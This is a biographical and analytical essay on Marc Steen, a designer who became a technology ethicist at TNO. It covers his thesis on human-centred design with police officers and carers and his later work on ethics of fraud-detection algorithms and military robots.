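# Marc Steen: from human-centred design research to the ethics of technology at TNO

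## Training, early jobs and work at TNO

Marc Steen (born 1967) is a Dutch industrial designer who became an ethicist of technology. He is a senior research scientist at TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, which does contract research for government and companies. He works on the ethics of data, algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI), often in justice and security. He came to this subject after about ten years in industry, and he does his ethics work inside projects that have a client, a budget and a planned result. His career is therefore a useful case for studying whether ethical questions can change a technology while people are still building it, and how much influence those questions have when a client is paying.

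### Delft and the first jobs

Steen received a master's degree in industrial design engineering from Delft University of Technology in 1991 and a PDEng in 1996. The PDEng is a post-master's degree in design, now called the EngD, and his recent biographies use the new name. His doctoral thesis, *The fragility of human-centred design* (Steen, 2008), also mentions two marketing diplomas and lists his early jobs without dates. The first is at Productcentrum TNO in Delft, so he had worked for TNO before his long stay there. He then worked at the Education Centre Dar-ul-Hikmat in Lahore, Pakistan, as a self-employed designer and engineer in Amsterdam, in the industrial design department at Delft, at Philips Consumer Electronics in Eindhoven, and finally at KPN Research in Leidschendam, the Dutch telephone company's laboratory.

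In Byford and Steen's *Doing Ethics with Marc Steen* (2023), an episode of the Machine Ethics Podcast, Steen recalls that at Delft it was normal to put people at the centre, to treat technology as a means and to take an interest in how innovation is organised. He still thinks of technology this way. He told the host, Ben Byford, that AI is "a bit of a silly term", since nobody calls a spade an artificial hand. Byford replied that a spade does not dig by itself. Steen answered that ChatGPT, then a few months old, gives back words when somebody gives it words. That is a fair description of a chatbot in the spring of 2023, but for software that carries out long tasks alone, Byford's point is stronger than Steen's.

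### From KPN Research to TNO

On 1 January 2003 KPN transferred its research division to TNO, where it became the core of a new institute, TNO Telecom. According to Lightwave's trade-press report *KPN transfers research unit to TNO* (2003), KPN did not charge TNO for the unit, which had more than 300 staff. TNO had about 5,000 staff at the time.

Steen very probably moved to TNO with KPN Research, the last employer he lists before TNO. The catalogue entry for a June 2004 conference paper, Steen, de Koning and Pikaart's *Exploring human centred approaches in market research and product development*, names TNO Telecom as a contributor. This is an inference, because TNO also put parts of its own institutes into TNO Telecom, so a researcher there in 2004 could have come from either KPN Research or TNO. Steen's thesis gives no date for the change of employer.

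By January 2006 he was at TNO Information and Communication Technology, where he worked as a consultant and project manager. His speciality was human-centred design. Designers who work this way develop a product in repeated rounds of research, design and evaluation, and its future users take part in those rounds. The International Organization for Standardization had set out four principles for it in 1999:

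- designers involve users actively and understand their tasks;
- they divide functions sensibly between people and technology;
- they repeat the cycle of designing and evaluating;
- they work in teams that combine several disciplines.

Steen accepted the list with a reservation about its first item, "user and task requirements". He preferred to speak of people and how they want to use technology, because a project that treats someone only as the user of one product leaves out most of that person's life. He contrasted human-centred design with what the industry calls technology push, in which engineers start from what a new technology can do and risk making something that people do not want or cannot use.

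### The 2006 essay prize

Steen's first public success was an essay for a competition held by the Dutch Advisory Council for Science and Technology Policy (AWT), an independent adviser to government and parliament. The council held the competition while preparing advice on open innovation, the idea that companies should develop new products with outsiders rather than in closed laboratories. AWT's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2005* (2006), mentions the competition. The council's ten members came from research institutes, universities and companies. One of them sat on TNO's executive board, but all served in a personal capacity.

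The council printed fifteen of the entries in AWT's *Open stellingen* (2006). To its surprise, one came from Henry Chesbrough, the American scholar whose book *Open Innovation* many of the other contestants were discussing. Steen's entry, "Open voor eindgebruikers" (Open for end-users), won first prize, according to the biography in his thesis.

Steen complained that talk about innovation covered competitors, suppliers, regional policy and intellectual property but left out the end user. Clients often replied that end users cannot say what they need, and that people have no idea when asked whether they need UMTS, the mobile network standard then arriving. Steen agreed, but he thought it was a bad question. In his view, a researcher learns more by asking people to describe an ordinary weekday and the problems that come up at work, because needs of this kind exist only in a situation. Steen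 himself did not need a mobile phone until his train ran late and somebody was waiting for him.

Steen took the text message as his test case. People in the industry often pointed out that no market researcher had invented it or foreseen its success. Steen argued that users had invented it, by finding a technical option and making something of it, and that researchers might have foreseen it if they had noticed colleagues leaving each other notes or pupils throwing them across a classroom. But such habits are easy to identify once a product has succeeded, and the essay gives no example of anyone identifying one beforehand. Another contestant, Rens Vandeberg, defended user involvement with empirical research on whether it raises an innovation's chance of success. Steen relied on cases from his own work and on two French philosophers, Emmanuel Levinas and Jacques Derrida, whom he drew on again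 in his thesis.

In the essay, Steen also distinguished two ways of closing the gap between designers and users. In empathic design, designers go to the users, for instance by spending a day with them at work and trying to see the job as they do. In participatory design, users come to the designers for a workshop where both look for the problem and for solutions, so users share in the designing as well as supplying information. Steen did not want either approach taken to its extreme. A designer with complete empathy would lose himself in other people's problems and start helping where he had nothing to add, while complete participation would let users hijack the project and waste the designers' expertise. He left open how much of each is right.

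The prize helped Steen in a practical way. He opens his thesis with a scripted meeting in which TNO's scientific director, who coordinates doctoral research funding, praises the award and promises to recommend a budget.

### Working for a client

TNO backed this research but also sold research, and these two roles are in tension. TNO's *Jaarverslag 2025* describes it as an organisation under public law, with a supervisory board and a separate council for defence research. Yet TNO earns money from commissions and has a stake in the technology they produce. TNO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists more spin-off companies and more holdings in technology firms among the year's results.

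The agreement with KPN shows how much a client could ask for. According to TNO's summary of the terms, KPN owned the intellectual property in the results of any project it commissioned. The two parties classed those results as "Generic" or "Specific", with "Specific" meaning directly relevant to KPN's market position. TNO Telecom needed KPN's permission to share Specific results with anyone else, and it could not give third parties its views on KPN's products or services at all. KPN also had a say in which fields of knowledge the institute developed, and TNO Telecom had to give strategically sensitive KPN projects priority over other clients' work. Some of these terms went beyond TNO's standard ones, so other TNO contracts did not necessarily include them. Under this agreement, a researcher who found something wrong with a KPN product could tell KPN but could do little else about it.

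Steen encountered the problem as a designer, before he worked on ethics. In the scripted meeting, he tells his colleagues that he wants to study human-centred design because he is frustrated. A team may use field studies, interviews and workshops with users to arrive at a design that it expects people to like, but a client who wants to do something else "can just do that". Teams also put what they had learned from users second when they settled on a technology in advance or judged a solution by its short-term finances.

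Steen openly acknowledges that he wrote the scripted scene to suit his purposes. He paraphrased what people had said at meetings in November 2005 and June 2006, and he improved some of his own answers. His colleagues read the script and agreed to appear in it, which makes outright invention unlikely. The scene is still one practitioner's account of his own projects, and it gives no count of how often clients overruled the findings.

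The scene also reflects well on TNO, because nobody in it tries to stop a study that will be critical of the organisation's own practice. The manager of Steen's business unit welcomes a view of innovation that is not only about technology or money, and then asks him to define its added value more clearly. A senior consultant wants recommendations that people can use. Both requests are friendly and reflect the fact that TNO has customers to serve.

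When Steen turned to ethics, colleagues, partners and clients began asking him to help them "with ethics", he told Byford. They pictured a roadblock that a project has to get past, or a rubber stamp that it earns by behaving well. Others wanted help with data protection, and Steen told them that they needed somebody with a legal background and that obeying the law is only one part of ethics. He offered a series of discussions alongside the project, in which the team itself raises the issues and looks at them from several sides.

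He says clients like this because they can continue their project, and adds that this is precisely the idea. That helps him get access to clients, but it also limits his advice. An adviser whose selling point is that work will continue is badly placed to conclude that it should stop, and the client who could ignore the users can also ignore the ethics.

### From design to ethics

Steen took a part-time doctorate between 2004 and 2008 on the ethics already present in design work, and his specialities widened in the years after it. TNO's profile page, *Marc Steen*, now lists value-sensitive design and responsible innovation alongside human-centred design. In value-sensitive design, designers ask people with different stakes in a technology what they value and what worries them, and then build those values into the product. Responsible innovation applies to a whole course of research and development.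 Those in charge try to anticipate its effects, involve the people it will affect, and change direction in response to what they learn. Both approaches take the practice of involving outsiders and revising the work repeatedly from human-centred design, but they extend it to people who don't use the technology, such as those whom an algorithm selects for investigation.

For the discussions themselves Steen works with four ethical perspectives. Take a system that picks out welfare claimants for a fraud check:

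| Perspective | What it is about | What one would ask of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Good and bad effects | Does the money recovered outweigh the harm to people wrongly picked out? |
| Duty ethics | Duties and rights | Does the agency respect the claimants' right to privacy? |
| Relational ethics | Interdependence and power | What can a claimant do against an agency that holds both the data and the benefit? |
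| Virtue ethics | The traits of character people need in order to live well together | Do the developers and officials have the courage and sense of justice to use it well, or to refuse? |

Steen often draws on virtue ethics in his projects, and the mission on his TNO profile, a just society in which people can live well together, is close to a definition of it. He does not treat any of the four ethical approaches as a source of final answers. When Byford asked him whether there are universal duties, he said no. He sees human rights as something people made while looking for ways to live together well. He also agreed with Byford that ethics is closer to reflection and discussion than to an equation. This position is defensible in philosophy, but it creates a practical problem at a place like TNO. If consequences favour one option and rights favour another, no rule settles the matter, so the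 decision falls to the project team and, ultimately, the client.

Steen later studied law at the Open Universiteit, the Dutch distance-learning university. He told Byford in May 2023 that he had started about two years earlier. The biography that accompanied the podcast lists no law degree, so he probably finished after that. His degree is an LLM in Constitutional Law and Jurisprudence. He passed summa cum laude, according to *Dr. Marc Steen*, a profile by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, where he later held a fellowship. "Jurisprudence" here translates the Dutch *encyclopedie*, the general theory of law, and the Open Universiteit offers the combination as one of five specialisations in its law master's.

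For a course on fundamental rights, he wrote about SyRI, a risk-scoring system that Dutch authorities used to look for welfare fraud. A court had ruled it unlawful under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. As Steen explained the reasoning, the government may look for fraud because taxpayers' money is at stake, but its method must have a legal basis, be proportionate to the aim, and do no more harm than any available alternative, and SyRI failed this test. Steen recognises that an ethicist in a project team cannot ban a system, but he hopes to make the people who build and use these algorithms aware of the same concerns well before anyone puts them into practice.

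## A doctoral study of designing with police officers and carers

Steen defended his thesis, *The fragility of human-centred design*, at Delft on 28 November 2008. From 2004 to 2007 he took part in "Humanization of Organization", a doctoral programme at the University for Humanistics in Utrecht. He had a supervisor from each university, a combination he called a bet. Jan Buijs was professor of innovation management at Delft, and Hugo Letiche was professor of meaning and organisation at Humanistics.

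Steen complained about his own conduct as well as about clients who overruled users. He called his workshops participatory, but users could take part only within the agenda he set, and he suspected that he was missing what really mattered to them. So his research asked broadly what happens in the practice of human-centred design and how that differs from its theory and principles.

He looked for the answer in FRUX, a telecom research project he was already working on. FRUX belonged to Freeband, a Dutch research programme with a budget of 60 million euros for 2004 to 2008. The Ministry of Economic Affairs paid half, and the participating companies, universities and institutes paid the rest. FRUX answered to the programme's committees and had no commissioning client, so if the users' views went missing, the team could not blame a client.

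The plan did specify in advance that the team would develop "we-centric" telecom applications for a smartphone or pocket computer, which suggest whom to contact and show whether that person is available. At that point, nobody had asked users whether they needed such applications.

### Studying his own team

Steen coordinated the part of FRUX that dealt with users, and he studied that part as a participant observer. He took notes, recorded workshops and meetings, and transcribed several of them. In 2006 he wrote a paper on each of the project's two cases and discussed the drafts with the colleagues who appeared in them.

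He had considered other methods, but experiments would have meant treating his colleagues as laboratory animals, and action research would have given them a say in his study, which he did not want. For a while he tried writing as a detached observer and called himself "Alex" in the transcripts. His supervisors and fellow students easily guessed who Alex was and questioned him about how Alex ran meetings. Letiche eventually told him that he was his own lab rat.

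So Steen turned to reflexivity, the practice of examining one's own role and influence in one's work. He wrote about his embarrassments and mixed motives alongside the events. He did not interview the police officers or carers for the thesis. A manager at TNO had suggested asking them whether they recognised themselves in his conclusions, but he answered that he was studying researchers and designers.

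### The police officers

The police case began with an idea from a team member who had been a community police officer for many years. Community officers look after one neighbourhood and spend much of their time talking with shopkeepers, schools and housing associations. He wanted to help them keep in touch with these contacts outside the police.

In July 2004 the team held a workshop with six officers who managed or coordinated community policing. Together they listed four problems:

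- officers on the street could not look up information;
- they made notes on paper and typed them in again at the station;
- managers did not know where their officers were;
- the force lacked good tools for communicating with outside partners.

The team picked the last problem, mainly because it matched the project's scope.

Seven team members then each spent a day with officers on duty. From their notes they wrote stories about fictional officers. In one story, an officer called Ad goes to a swimming pool where teenagers have been causing trouble and finds that his contact there has the day off. The story implied that Ad needed a telecom application. In October, four of the officers they had followed discussed the stories at a second workshop and disagreed. They thought Ad's visit was worthwhile anyway, because it is good to show your face and meet the other staff. They said that contact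 with outsiders was going well and that they wanted access to police information from their cars.

They also suggested that emergency officers on their way to an address could use the knowledge of community officers, who know a great deal about local people that isn't in any database. In response, the team changed its goal from contact with outsiders to cooperation between officers.

The result was an application called PolicePointer. When a report comes in, it is meant to search the police database for officers who have dealt with similar reports, or with the same place or person, check whether they are available, and send their names to the officer on the way. Two more workshops, in August and November 2005, changed the design. Community officers pointed out that a colleague rushing to an emergency may not stop to call anyone, so the team decided to alert both officers so that either could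 call. Emergency officers said that they, too, saw things on their night rounds that would help community officers, and the exchange of knowledge became mutual.

In July 2006, five officers tried a prototype for two days. The automatic search did not exist yet, so a team member sat in the emergency room and searched the database by hand. Few incidents occurred, but the officers were still positive, especially about using it in situations with no standard procedure. A master's student later estimated that PolicePointer could help with a quarter of all reports, but the relevant incidents happened mostly in the evening or at night, when community officers were off duty.

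The officers clearly influenced the design, but only on subjects that the team was willing to discuss. They kept bringing up their information systems, and the team avoided the subject. An engineer feared opening a Pandora's box, and Steen admits that such systems reminded him of filling in his own timesheets. The team became interested in the police database once its own application needed the data.

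Over lunch at the last workshop, the officers complained heatedly about new woollen uniform trousers. They had to kneel in mud, and they could not wash wool at home as they did cotton. The team did not pursue the complaint. Steen later thought the team could have learned from it how officers react when management imposes an innovation on them, as it would with PolicePointer.

At a review meeting in May 2006, Steen estimated that the team had spent two per cent of its time face to face with officers. The colleague who arranged contact with the police objected that the team had also read a lot about police work. Another colleague thought two per cent was very little, because interviews and focus groups could take up a third of the budget in many of her projects.

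### The carers

The second case was about informal carers, who look after somebody with dementia at home, often their husband or wife. The team was larger and more divided. Researchers from a university hospital had already planned an information service for carers, and WeCare, the telecom application that Steen coordinated, had to compete with it for staff and programmers.

To get a reliable picture of needs, the hospital researchers interviewed 236 people with dementia and 322 carers between the summers of 2005 and 2006, using standard questionnaires. In the preliminary results, 40.5 per cent of carers reported an unmet need connected with memory, but only 12.9 per cent of the people with dementia did.

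Meanwhile, other team members visited support groups and interviewed carers informally, and in 2006 two of them held three rounds of interviews with four carers. The hospital researchers asked why this was necessary when the survey had produced so much data. One of them warned that meeting a single carer leaves a strong impression but is still only one observation. A colleague on the design side replied by e-mail that she had read the survey reports and still needed to speak with carers herself. Both were right, because a survey can show how common a problem is and a long conversation gives a designer something to work from. But for months neither group made much use of the other's findings.

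The team also kept redefining the problem. In July 2005 they saw it as carers worrying about days when the person with dementia has nothing to do, and in September as carers getting little help from others. In November they combined the two. Only three people, including Steen, had attended both the July and September meetings.

With WeCare, a carer enters a request for help, and the system compares it with the calendars and profiles of relatives, friends and neighbours. It sends the request to the best match and, if that person declines, to the next. The team had a partly working prototype in the spring of 2008 and discussed it with six carers in June. The carers liked the automatic matching but saw having to keep calendars up to date as a weakness. All six already used a similar website, so they were probably more comfortable with the idea than most carers would be.

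### Two tensions

Steen had reviewed six approaches to human-centred design before he analysed the cases, and he found two tensions in all of them. One is between the influence of designers and the influence of users. The other is between understanding a situation as it is and imagining how it ought to be. He placed the approaches as follows:

| Starting point | Users come to the designers | Designers go to the users |
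|---|---|---|
| The situation as it is | Participatory design | Applied ethnography: observing people in their own surroundings |
| Both | Lead user approach: working with people who already invent their own solutions | Contextual design: studying a present situation and applying the findings in a design |
| The situation as it ought to be | Co-design: helping ordinary people to invent and express ideas | Empathic design |

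The FRUX team mixed these approaches, and both tensions remained. Steen interpreted the tensions through the two philosophers from his prize essay, using Levinas for the relation between designers and users and Derrida for the relation between what is and what ought to be.

For Levinas, ethics begins when I meet another person, whose face makes a claim on me before I know anything about them. I have to respond, but I am free to choose how. Gathering knowledge puts this at risk, because I tend to fit the other person into ideas I already have, which Levinas calls grasping. Steen found an example in his own attitude to the carers' survey. He saw tables and percentages and assumed that the interviews were a sterile exercise. Towards the end of the fieldwork, one of the researchers, whom he had never asked about the interviews, mentioned that many interviewees had cried.

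From Derrida, Steen took the idea that a decision that only applies existing knowledge or rules is not a real decision, and that inventing by following a programme produces more of the same. He linked this to a project's need to stay open to what other people bring (openness) and also to reach conclusions (closure). His example is a creative session for the carers' project in June 2006. Halfway through, the organisers told the twelve participants to choose ideas that fitted the project's scope. One group proposed a home with sensors that would, for instance, light the way to the toilet at night. Another proposed a ring that could locate a person who had got lost. After the session, and partly through Steen's influence, the team chose the third idea, WeCare, which ranked people by relevance and availability, much as PolicePointer did.

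Steen started out believing that designers should meet users with a blank mind. By the end he thought they should bring their own skills and ideas, and balance these against what users bring.

Letiche objected to this use of Levinas. In Levinas's philosophy, the other person is already there and nobody chooses whether to let them in, whereas human-centred design treats involving others as optional and as a means to an end. Steen answered that designers cannot choose whether to be in an ethical relation but can choose how to act in it. In the scripted version of this exchange, Letiche replies, "Well, sort of." Steen admits that he picked concepts the way a designer picks parts from a supplier's catalogue.

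Steen argues that the team closed some questions too early and left others open for too long. Both may be true, but in practice a coordinator cannot use the ideas of openness and closure to tell which mistake he is making at the time. Steen also says he does not want to judge the project as good or bad, yet he concludes that the team could have moved further towards the users.

### What one project can show

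A study of one project is enough to show that good intentions do not guarantee users a say. The FRUX team wanted to involve users and nobody ordered it not to, yet it still steered away from much of what they said. As an insider, Steen could see how this happened by comparing the team's lively notes from its days with the police to the bland stories it made from them. An outsider would have had only the final reports, which contained the stories but not the notes.

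The study cannot show how common any of this is. FRUX was unusual, with part-time staff from many organisations, and an external review in 2007 found that it had too many topics. Steen did not try to find out whether more contact with users would have produced better applications, and the study could not have shown this without a second project for comparison.

The study's largest problem is that Steen was partly responsible for what he observed. He says he may simply have been a bad coordinator, and also points to the project's structure and staff changes. The project team also began to give more attention to human-centred design, partly because he was studying it.

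Steen defends this involvement by arguing that reflexivity turns it into an advantage. Letiche had advised him to treat the problem as an opportunity, and some of the best passages in the thesis support that advice. For instance, Steen noticed that his team could hardly cooperate while designing a tool to help carers do so. An outsider could have seen the quarrels, but not the coordinator's fear of losing team members if he pressed for a decision. Still, reflexivity can only correct what the writer notices and is willing to admit. Steen's colleagues read drafts, and the main ones approved the accounts, which is a useful check on the facts. The police officers and carers had no opportunity to respond in this way.

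The thesis ends with three tentative recommendations, which Steen says he had not yet formally tried out or evaluated. Designers should organise meetings with users more like a dialogue, team members should talk about their work in more personal terms, and managers should let problems and solutions develop together. The carers' project included something like an informal trial of the second. When Steen asked colleagues in September 2005 to describe what they had felt during interviews, a hospital researcher objected and asked for the survey data instead. Six months later, the designer sent an e-mail about why she needed her own interviews, which was also personal, and it improved cooperation.

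### From the thesis to the virtues

Between 2011 and 2015 Steen developed the thesis into an account of the ethics already present in design work. "Human-Centered Design as a Fragile Encounter" (Design Issues, 2012) kept the thesis's description of the process as fragile, meaning that it can be beautiful and can easily break. In 2013 he named five virtues that people need in participatory design: cooperation, curiosity, creativity, empowerment and reflexivity.

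The thesis mentioned virtue ethics only in passing, in the same parenthesis as pragmatism, the philosophical tradition that looks to practical consequences and joint problem-solving. In his later handbook chapter *Human-Centred Design and its inherent ethical qualities*, Steen uses both, along with the ethics of encounter he had taken from Levinas, to discuss three design projects. He applies virtue ethics to what the participants feel, think and do, the ethics of encounter to their meetings, and pragmatism to project management.

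The virtues are easier for a project team to use than the philosophy of the thesis. A designer can practise curiosity by asking officers about their trousers or asking a researcher about her interviews. Empowerment is harder to practise because it depends on who sets the agenda and controls the budget, and the users in FRUX did neither.

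## Algorithms and robots in justice, security and defence

The officers in FRUX could tell the designers what was wrong with PolicePointer, but a benefit claimant whom an algorithm picks out for a fraud check has no such opportunity and may not know that the algorithm exists. After the thesis, Steen paid increasing attention to people in the claimant's position. In a talk in Eindhoven, *Responsible Innovation for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, he quoted the aim of making systems "acceptable to end-users" and asked whether that was the best his audience could aspire to. He then turned to Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, which describes how algorithms in insurance, education and policing can harm the poor.

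Three of Steen's papers from this turn concern responsible innovation. TNO lists a 2020 case study, written with Joram Nauta, on the advantages and disadvantages of societal engagement at a research and technology organisation. "Slow Innovation" (2021) argues that responsible innovation in general needs the reflexivity that Steen practised in his thesis. In *Virtue Ethics for Responsible Innovation*, Steen, Sand and Van de Poel (2021) discussed a conflict within the term, since responsibility suggests care and caution while innovation suggests speed and risk. They proposed focusing on the people who innovate and asking which virtues they need.

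That relies heavily on character. A conscientious team can still build a system that goes wrong years after the team has moved on, and Steen was also working on this problem.

### Two careful projects

Steen, Timan and van de Poel (2021), in *Responsible innovation, anticipation and responsiveness*, studied two Dutch algorithms that advise officials. They chose projects whose staff meant well and worked carefully, because the literature already had plenty of bad examples, such as SyRI, which the court had forbidden in February 2020. That ruling and similar resistance had led the Dutch government to produce a toolbox for ethically responsible innovation.

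The researchers interviewed people involved in the two projects and read internal and public documents. They compared each project with four principles that a European Commission expert group published in 2019: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people can understand and explain what a system does.

The first algorithm belongs to the Central Judicial Collection Agency (CJIB), which collects fines. Someone who ignores a speeding ticket of 100 euros gets a demand for 150, then one for 300, and then a visit from a bailiff. Eventually the state can seize the person's car or imprison them for up to seven days. The CJIB wanted to telephone people before their cases went that far. Its algorithm uses only the agency's own data (the current fine, other open fines and payment history) to list people who would probably pay if reminded or offered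 a payment arrangement. Staff then decide whom to call. The agency chose a simple model with fixed cut-off points because staff could explain it, although a more complex model might have performed better.

The National Police were developing the second algorithm, which estimates how likely a person is to behave violently. Experts drew up a list of words associated with violence, such as "confused", "crisis", "psychotic" and "alcohol". The algorithm searches five years of police reports about the person for these words and produces a score. PolicePointer also searched police records, but to find a colleague to call. The police planned to use the new algorithm first for research and briefings. Later, staff in an intelligence centre would weigh the score against other sources and advise officers on their way to an incident.

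The researchers concluded that both projects largely followed the four principles. For the CJIB the evidence is fairly good. A wrong call wastes a few minutes. The agency worried more about people who needed help and did not get a call, so it checked some of the cases the algorithm had not selected. The police case is weaker. The word list is easy to inspect but can still be unfair, and officers write "confused" and "psychotic" about people who are ill. On bias, the paper relies largely on the existence of police protocols. It also leaves out privacy and data protection, partly because the teams knew the law and complied with it. That is a large omission fifteen months after a court stopped SyRI on privacy grounds. Both systems were still experimental, and neither had a settled way for citizens to contest a decision.

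### How a careful system can drift

The rest of the paper is about unintended, higher-order effects. A team can often foresee that A will influence B, but it is much harder to foresee what happens when B also influences A, several such loops interact and people change their behaviour in response. The authors illustrate this with the story of British officials in colonial Delhi who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People began breeding cobras, and when the officials stopped paying, the breeders released their snakes.

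They found several ways in which something similar could happen to an algorithm that advises officials. Staff who are used to its advice may click "okay" without thinking, so that the human check becomes a formality. An organisation that has bought an expensive system may come to value what the system can calculate above what experienced staff know. Each false alarm takes up an investigator's time, whereas a missed case adds no visible expense to a quarterly report, so an organisation that keeps adjusting its system to save money may gradually make it miss more cases.

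A project like the CJIB's could drift towards what the authors call low-hanging fruit. If managers judge the telephone calls by how many people pay afterwards, staff can get the best results by calling people who are very willing and able to pay. The results then look excellent, but the people heading for debt get no call. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

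The authors say that they were speculating, and they did not claim that any of this would happen at the CJIB or the police. To find out, somebody would have to go back after some years of use and compare the system's errors and its users' habits with those at the start. The authors recommend looking at the whole organisation over time and setting up ways for both officials and citizens to correct the system. Such corrections cost money after the project's budget has run out, and by then a research organisation like TNO has usually left.

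### Two soldiers and five robots

Steen, Timan and colleagues (2024), in *We need better images of AI and better conversations about AI*, extended this argument to how people draw and discuss AI. The article appeared online in October 2024 and in the 2025 volume of AI & Society. Their co-authors, Jurriaan van Diggelen and Steven Vethman, also worked at TNO. The four object to the usual pictures of shiny white humanoid robots and floating blue brains, because people who picture AI this way say things like "this robot will solve problem X" in project meetings, and then discover how much of their organisation has to change before the robot is any use.

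Their alternative comes from cybernetics, a field of the 1950s and 1960s that studied how people, machines and surroundings steer one another through feedback. In their example, two soldiers and five dog-like robots search buildings after an attack, where there may be wounded people and it may be dangerous to enter. The usual drawing has two feedback loops. In one, a robot uses its own sensors to adjust its movements, for instance on a flight of steps. In the other, the soldiers look at the robot's camera images and send it to new coordinates.

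A wider drawing adds more:

- The soldiers report to commanders, who can take weightier decisions and answer for them.
- Soldiers and commanders store what they have learned and use it in later missions.
- Information goes back to the developers, who can improve the software.
- Experience reaches the law, for example the rules on soldiers' working conditions or on liability for harm that robots cause.

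The wider diagram gives lawyers and ethicists something to refer to in meetings and makes it harder to forget who is responsible. But the loops run at different speeds. A robot corrects its footing in a fraction of a second, a commander may need minutes, and legislation takes years, so most of the added loops can only improve the next mission. The authors say that feedback has to reach the right people at the right moment and in a form they can act on. This is the difficult part, and drawing a loop does not achieve it. They also leave open whether robots that keep learning alongside soldiers will stay reliable and safe.

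Steen has written two other papers on defence. A 2023 paper uses his four ethical perspectives to explore meaningful human control of drones, the idea that people should be able to steer what a machine does and answer for it. A 2024 paper offers a framework for addressing ethical, legal and societal questions about technologies that enhance soldiers' performance. The soldier who uses such a technology is also the person subject to it, and may not be free to refuse.

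### What "98% accurate" leaves out

The second half of the article is about fraud detection. Developers usually discuss fraud detection systems using an error matrix, a table of the four ways a flag can be right or wrong. Steen and colleagues often heard people at work say that an algorithm was "98% accurate", and they object that the figure depends on many unstated assumptions.

One problem is that most of the people flagged by an accurate system can be innocent. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of 100,000 people commit fraud, and that a system is right about 98% of the fraudsters and 98% of the honest people. It flags 980 of the 1,000 fraudsters and 1,980 of the 99,000 honest people. The system is 98% accurate, compared with 99% for one that never flagged anybody, and about two thirds of the 2,960 people it flags are innocent.

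This arithmetic still takes the four boxes for granted, and the authors go further by asking who ends up in each of them:

| Box | People in the invented example | Cases the authors bring in |
|---|---|---|
| True positive: flagged, fraud | 980 | Someone who made a mistake on a complicated form; someone who did not report groceries from a relative |
| False positive: flagged, honest | 1,980 | Members of a group that the system flags too often, as happened in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal |
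| True negative: not flagged, honest | 97,020 | Companies that pay lawyers millions to avoid tax legally; households that get an energy tax cut they do not need |
| False negative: not flagged, fraud | 20 | People who do not fit the usual pattern and whom nobody investigates |

The groceries case is the best of these. The system has made no error under the rules, and a better algorithm would catch more people like this. A data scientist working alone would probably never ask whether the rules are right to treat them as fraudsters. The tax lawyers raise a different problem. A municipality that commissions a check on welfare claimants has no power over corporate tax, so a project team can agree that the system targets minor offenders and still be unable to change that.

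An agency that only investigates the people it has flagged cannot fill in the last box, because it never learns whom it missed. The authors suggest also investigating a random sample of the others. In the invented example, that would mean checking almost 5,000 unflagged people to find one fraudster. They also cite a procedure by Vethman and others, in which an agency first investigates a random group and then runs the algorithm on the same people to see whom it would have flagged. This shows both kinds of error before the algorithm has affected anyone, but with fraud at 1% an agency would have to investigate 1,000 people, nearly all of them innocent, to find about ten cases.

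Whether a flagged case counts as a true or false positive depends on human judgement. Smart Check, an algorithm in Amsterdam's public register, estimates whether someone is eligible for a benefit and flags doubtful cases for an investigator. Suppose the investigator has heard that a claimant keeps cars at friends' houses under other names, but has no solid evidence. If the investigator records a true positive, the algorithm learns from a rumour, but otherwise it may learn to ignore similar cases that are real. Either way, developers will later treat the investigator's guess as correct when they measure the algorithm's accuracy.

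The article's two proposals, the wider drawing and the extended matrix, are thought experiments that were not tested in a trial. The authors report from experience that questioning the four boxes helps people from different disciplines to talk, but they wonder whether team members in an ordinary project would feel safe enough to question them.

### Working alone and reasoning better than people

According to the article, the popular pictures mislead because they suggest that AI can work independently of people and reason better than they can. This criticism has become much less accurate since the article was submitted in January 2023. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found that models can complete increasingly long tasks on their own, and that this length has grown rapidly. In March 2025 the best public models succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled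 person about an hour. The 2021 paper's remark that computers cannot take context into account and lack common sense is fair about a list of words like the one the police used, but wrong about the best models of 2026.

The authors' other claim, that results depend on the organisation around the system, holds even if AI is highly capable. In the case of the unreported groceries, a capable model might well produce a better argument than a hurried investigator, but the municipality would still have to decide whether to use it for that, and the claimant would still need somebody to appeal to. More capable systems also make the 2021 worry about drift more serious, because officials have less reason to look closely at advice that is nearly always good, and soldiers will give fewer orders to robots that need fewer.

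Steen has said little about where this is heading. In the 2023 podcast with Byford, he mentioned the fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, might take over the world. He said that "way, way, way before that" there were much more real risks, such as algorithms that make existing injustices worse and companies that use AI to produce thousands of unreliable news articles to sell advertising. He said he was not really afraid of technology, but was sometimes afraid of evil people using it. He does not appear to have written about superintelligence or human extinction. The images article uses the word "existential" for the risk that, according to AI companies, countries run by staying out of the AI race.

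He also repeated the political scientist David Runciman's point that corporations and states are artificial things too and have had enormous power for centuries. In what he called stereotypes, Steen said that corporations have too much power in the United States and the state has too much in China. He hoped that the European Union would leave more power to citizens. He therefore asks who is using a system before he asks how clever it is.

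Steen's colleagues had similar views. A month before the recording, TNO's *Giant AI goes down the European road* (2023), which does not quote Steen, responded to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause in AI development. TNO supported the call for reflection and said it was giving priority to AI safety research, but thought the pause ignored the geopolitics of an arms race. Leon Kester, who works on AI safety at TNO, said that people overestimated AI if they thought AGI was imminent, and underestimated the damage AI was already doing to knowledge and science.

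Steen was right that the present harms were real, and events in Dutch courts and benefit offices had already proved it. But the order in which dangers arrive settles priorities only if the later one is far off and work on it can wait. That is much harder to assume now than in the spring of 2023, because AI models are completing longer and longer tasks by themselves.

### The 2026 guide to profiling algorithms

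TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) describes a guide that the Dutch standards body NEN published in June 2026 for public organisations that use algorithms to select or profile citizens. Thirty-five organisations, including the tax administration and the interior ministry, worked on it for more than a year. The voluntary, 65-page guide works as a checklist covering the algorithm's purpose and context, its data and assumptions, testing and monitoring, and transparency and accountability. It is meant especially for simple, rule-based systems that fall outside the European AI Act, a category that includes many government algorithms.

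TNO supplied technical expertise on designing algorithms and measuring bias. Its article quotes Cor Veenman, a senior scientist who has also published with Steen, but does not mention Steen, so there are no grounds for crediting Steen with the guide.

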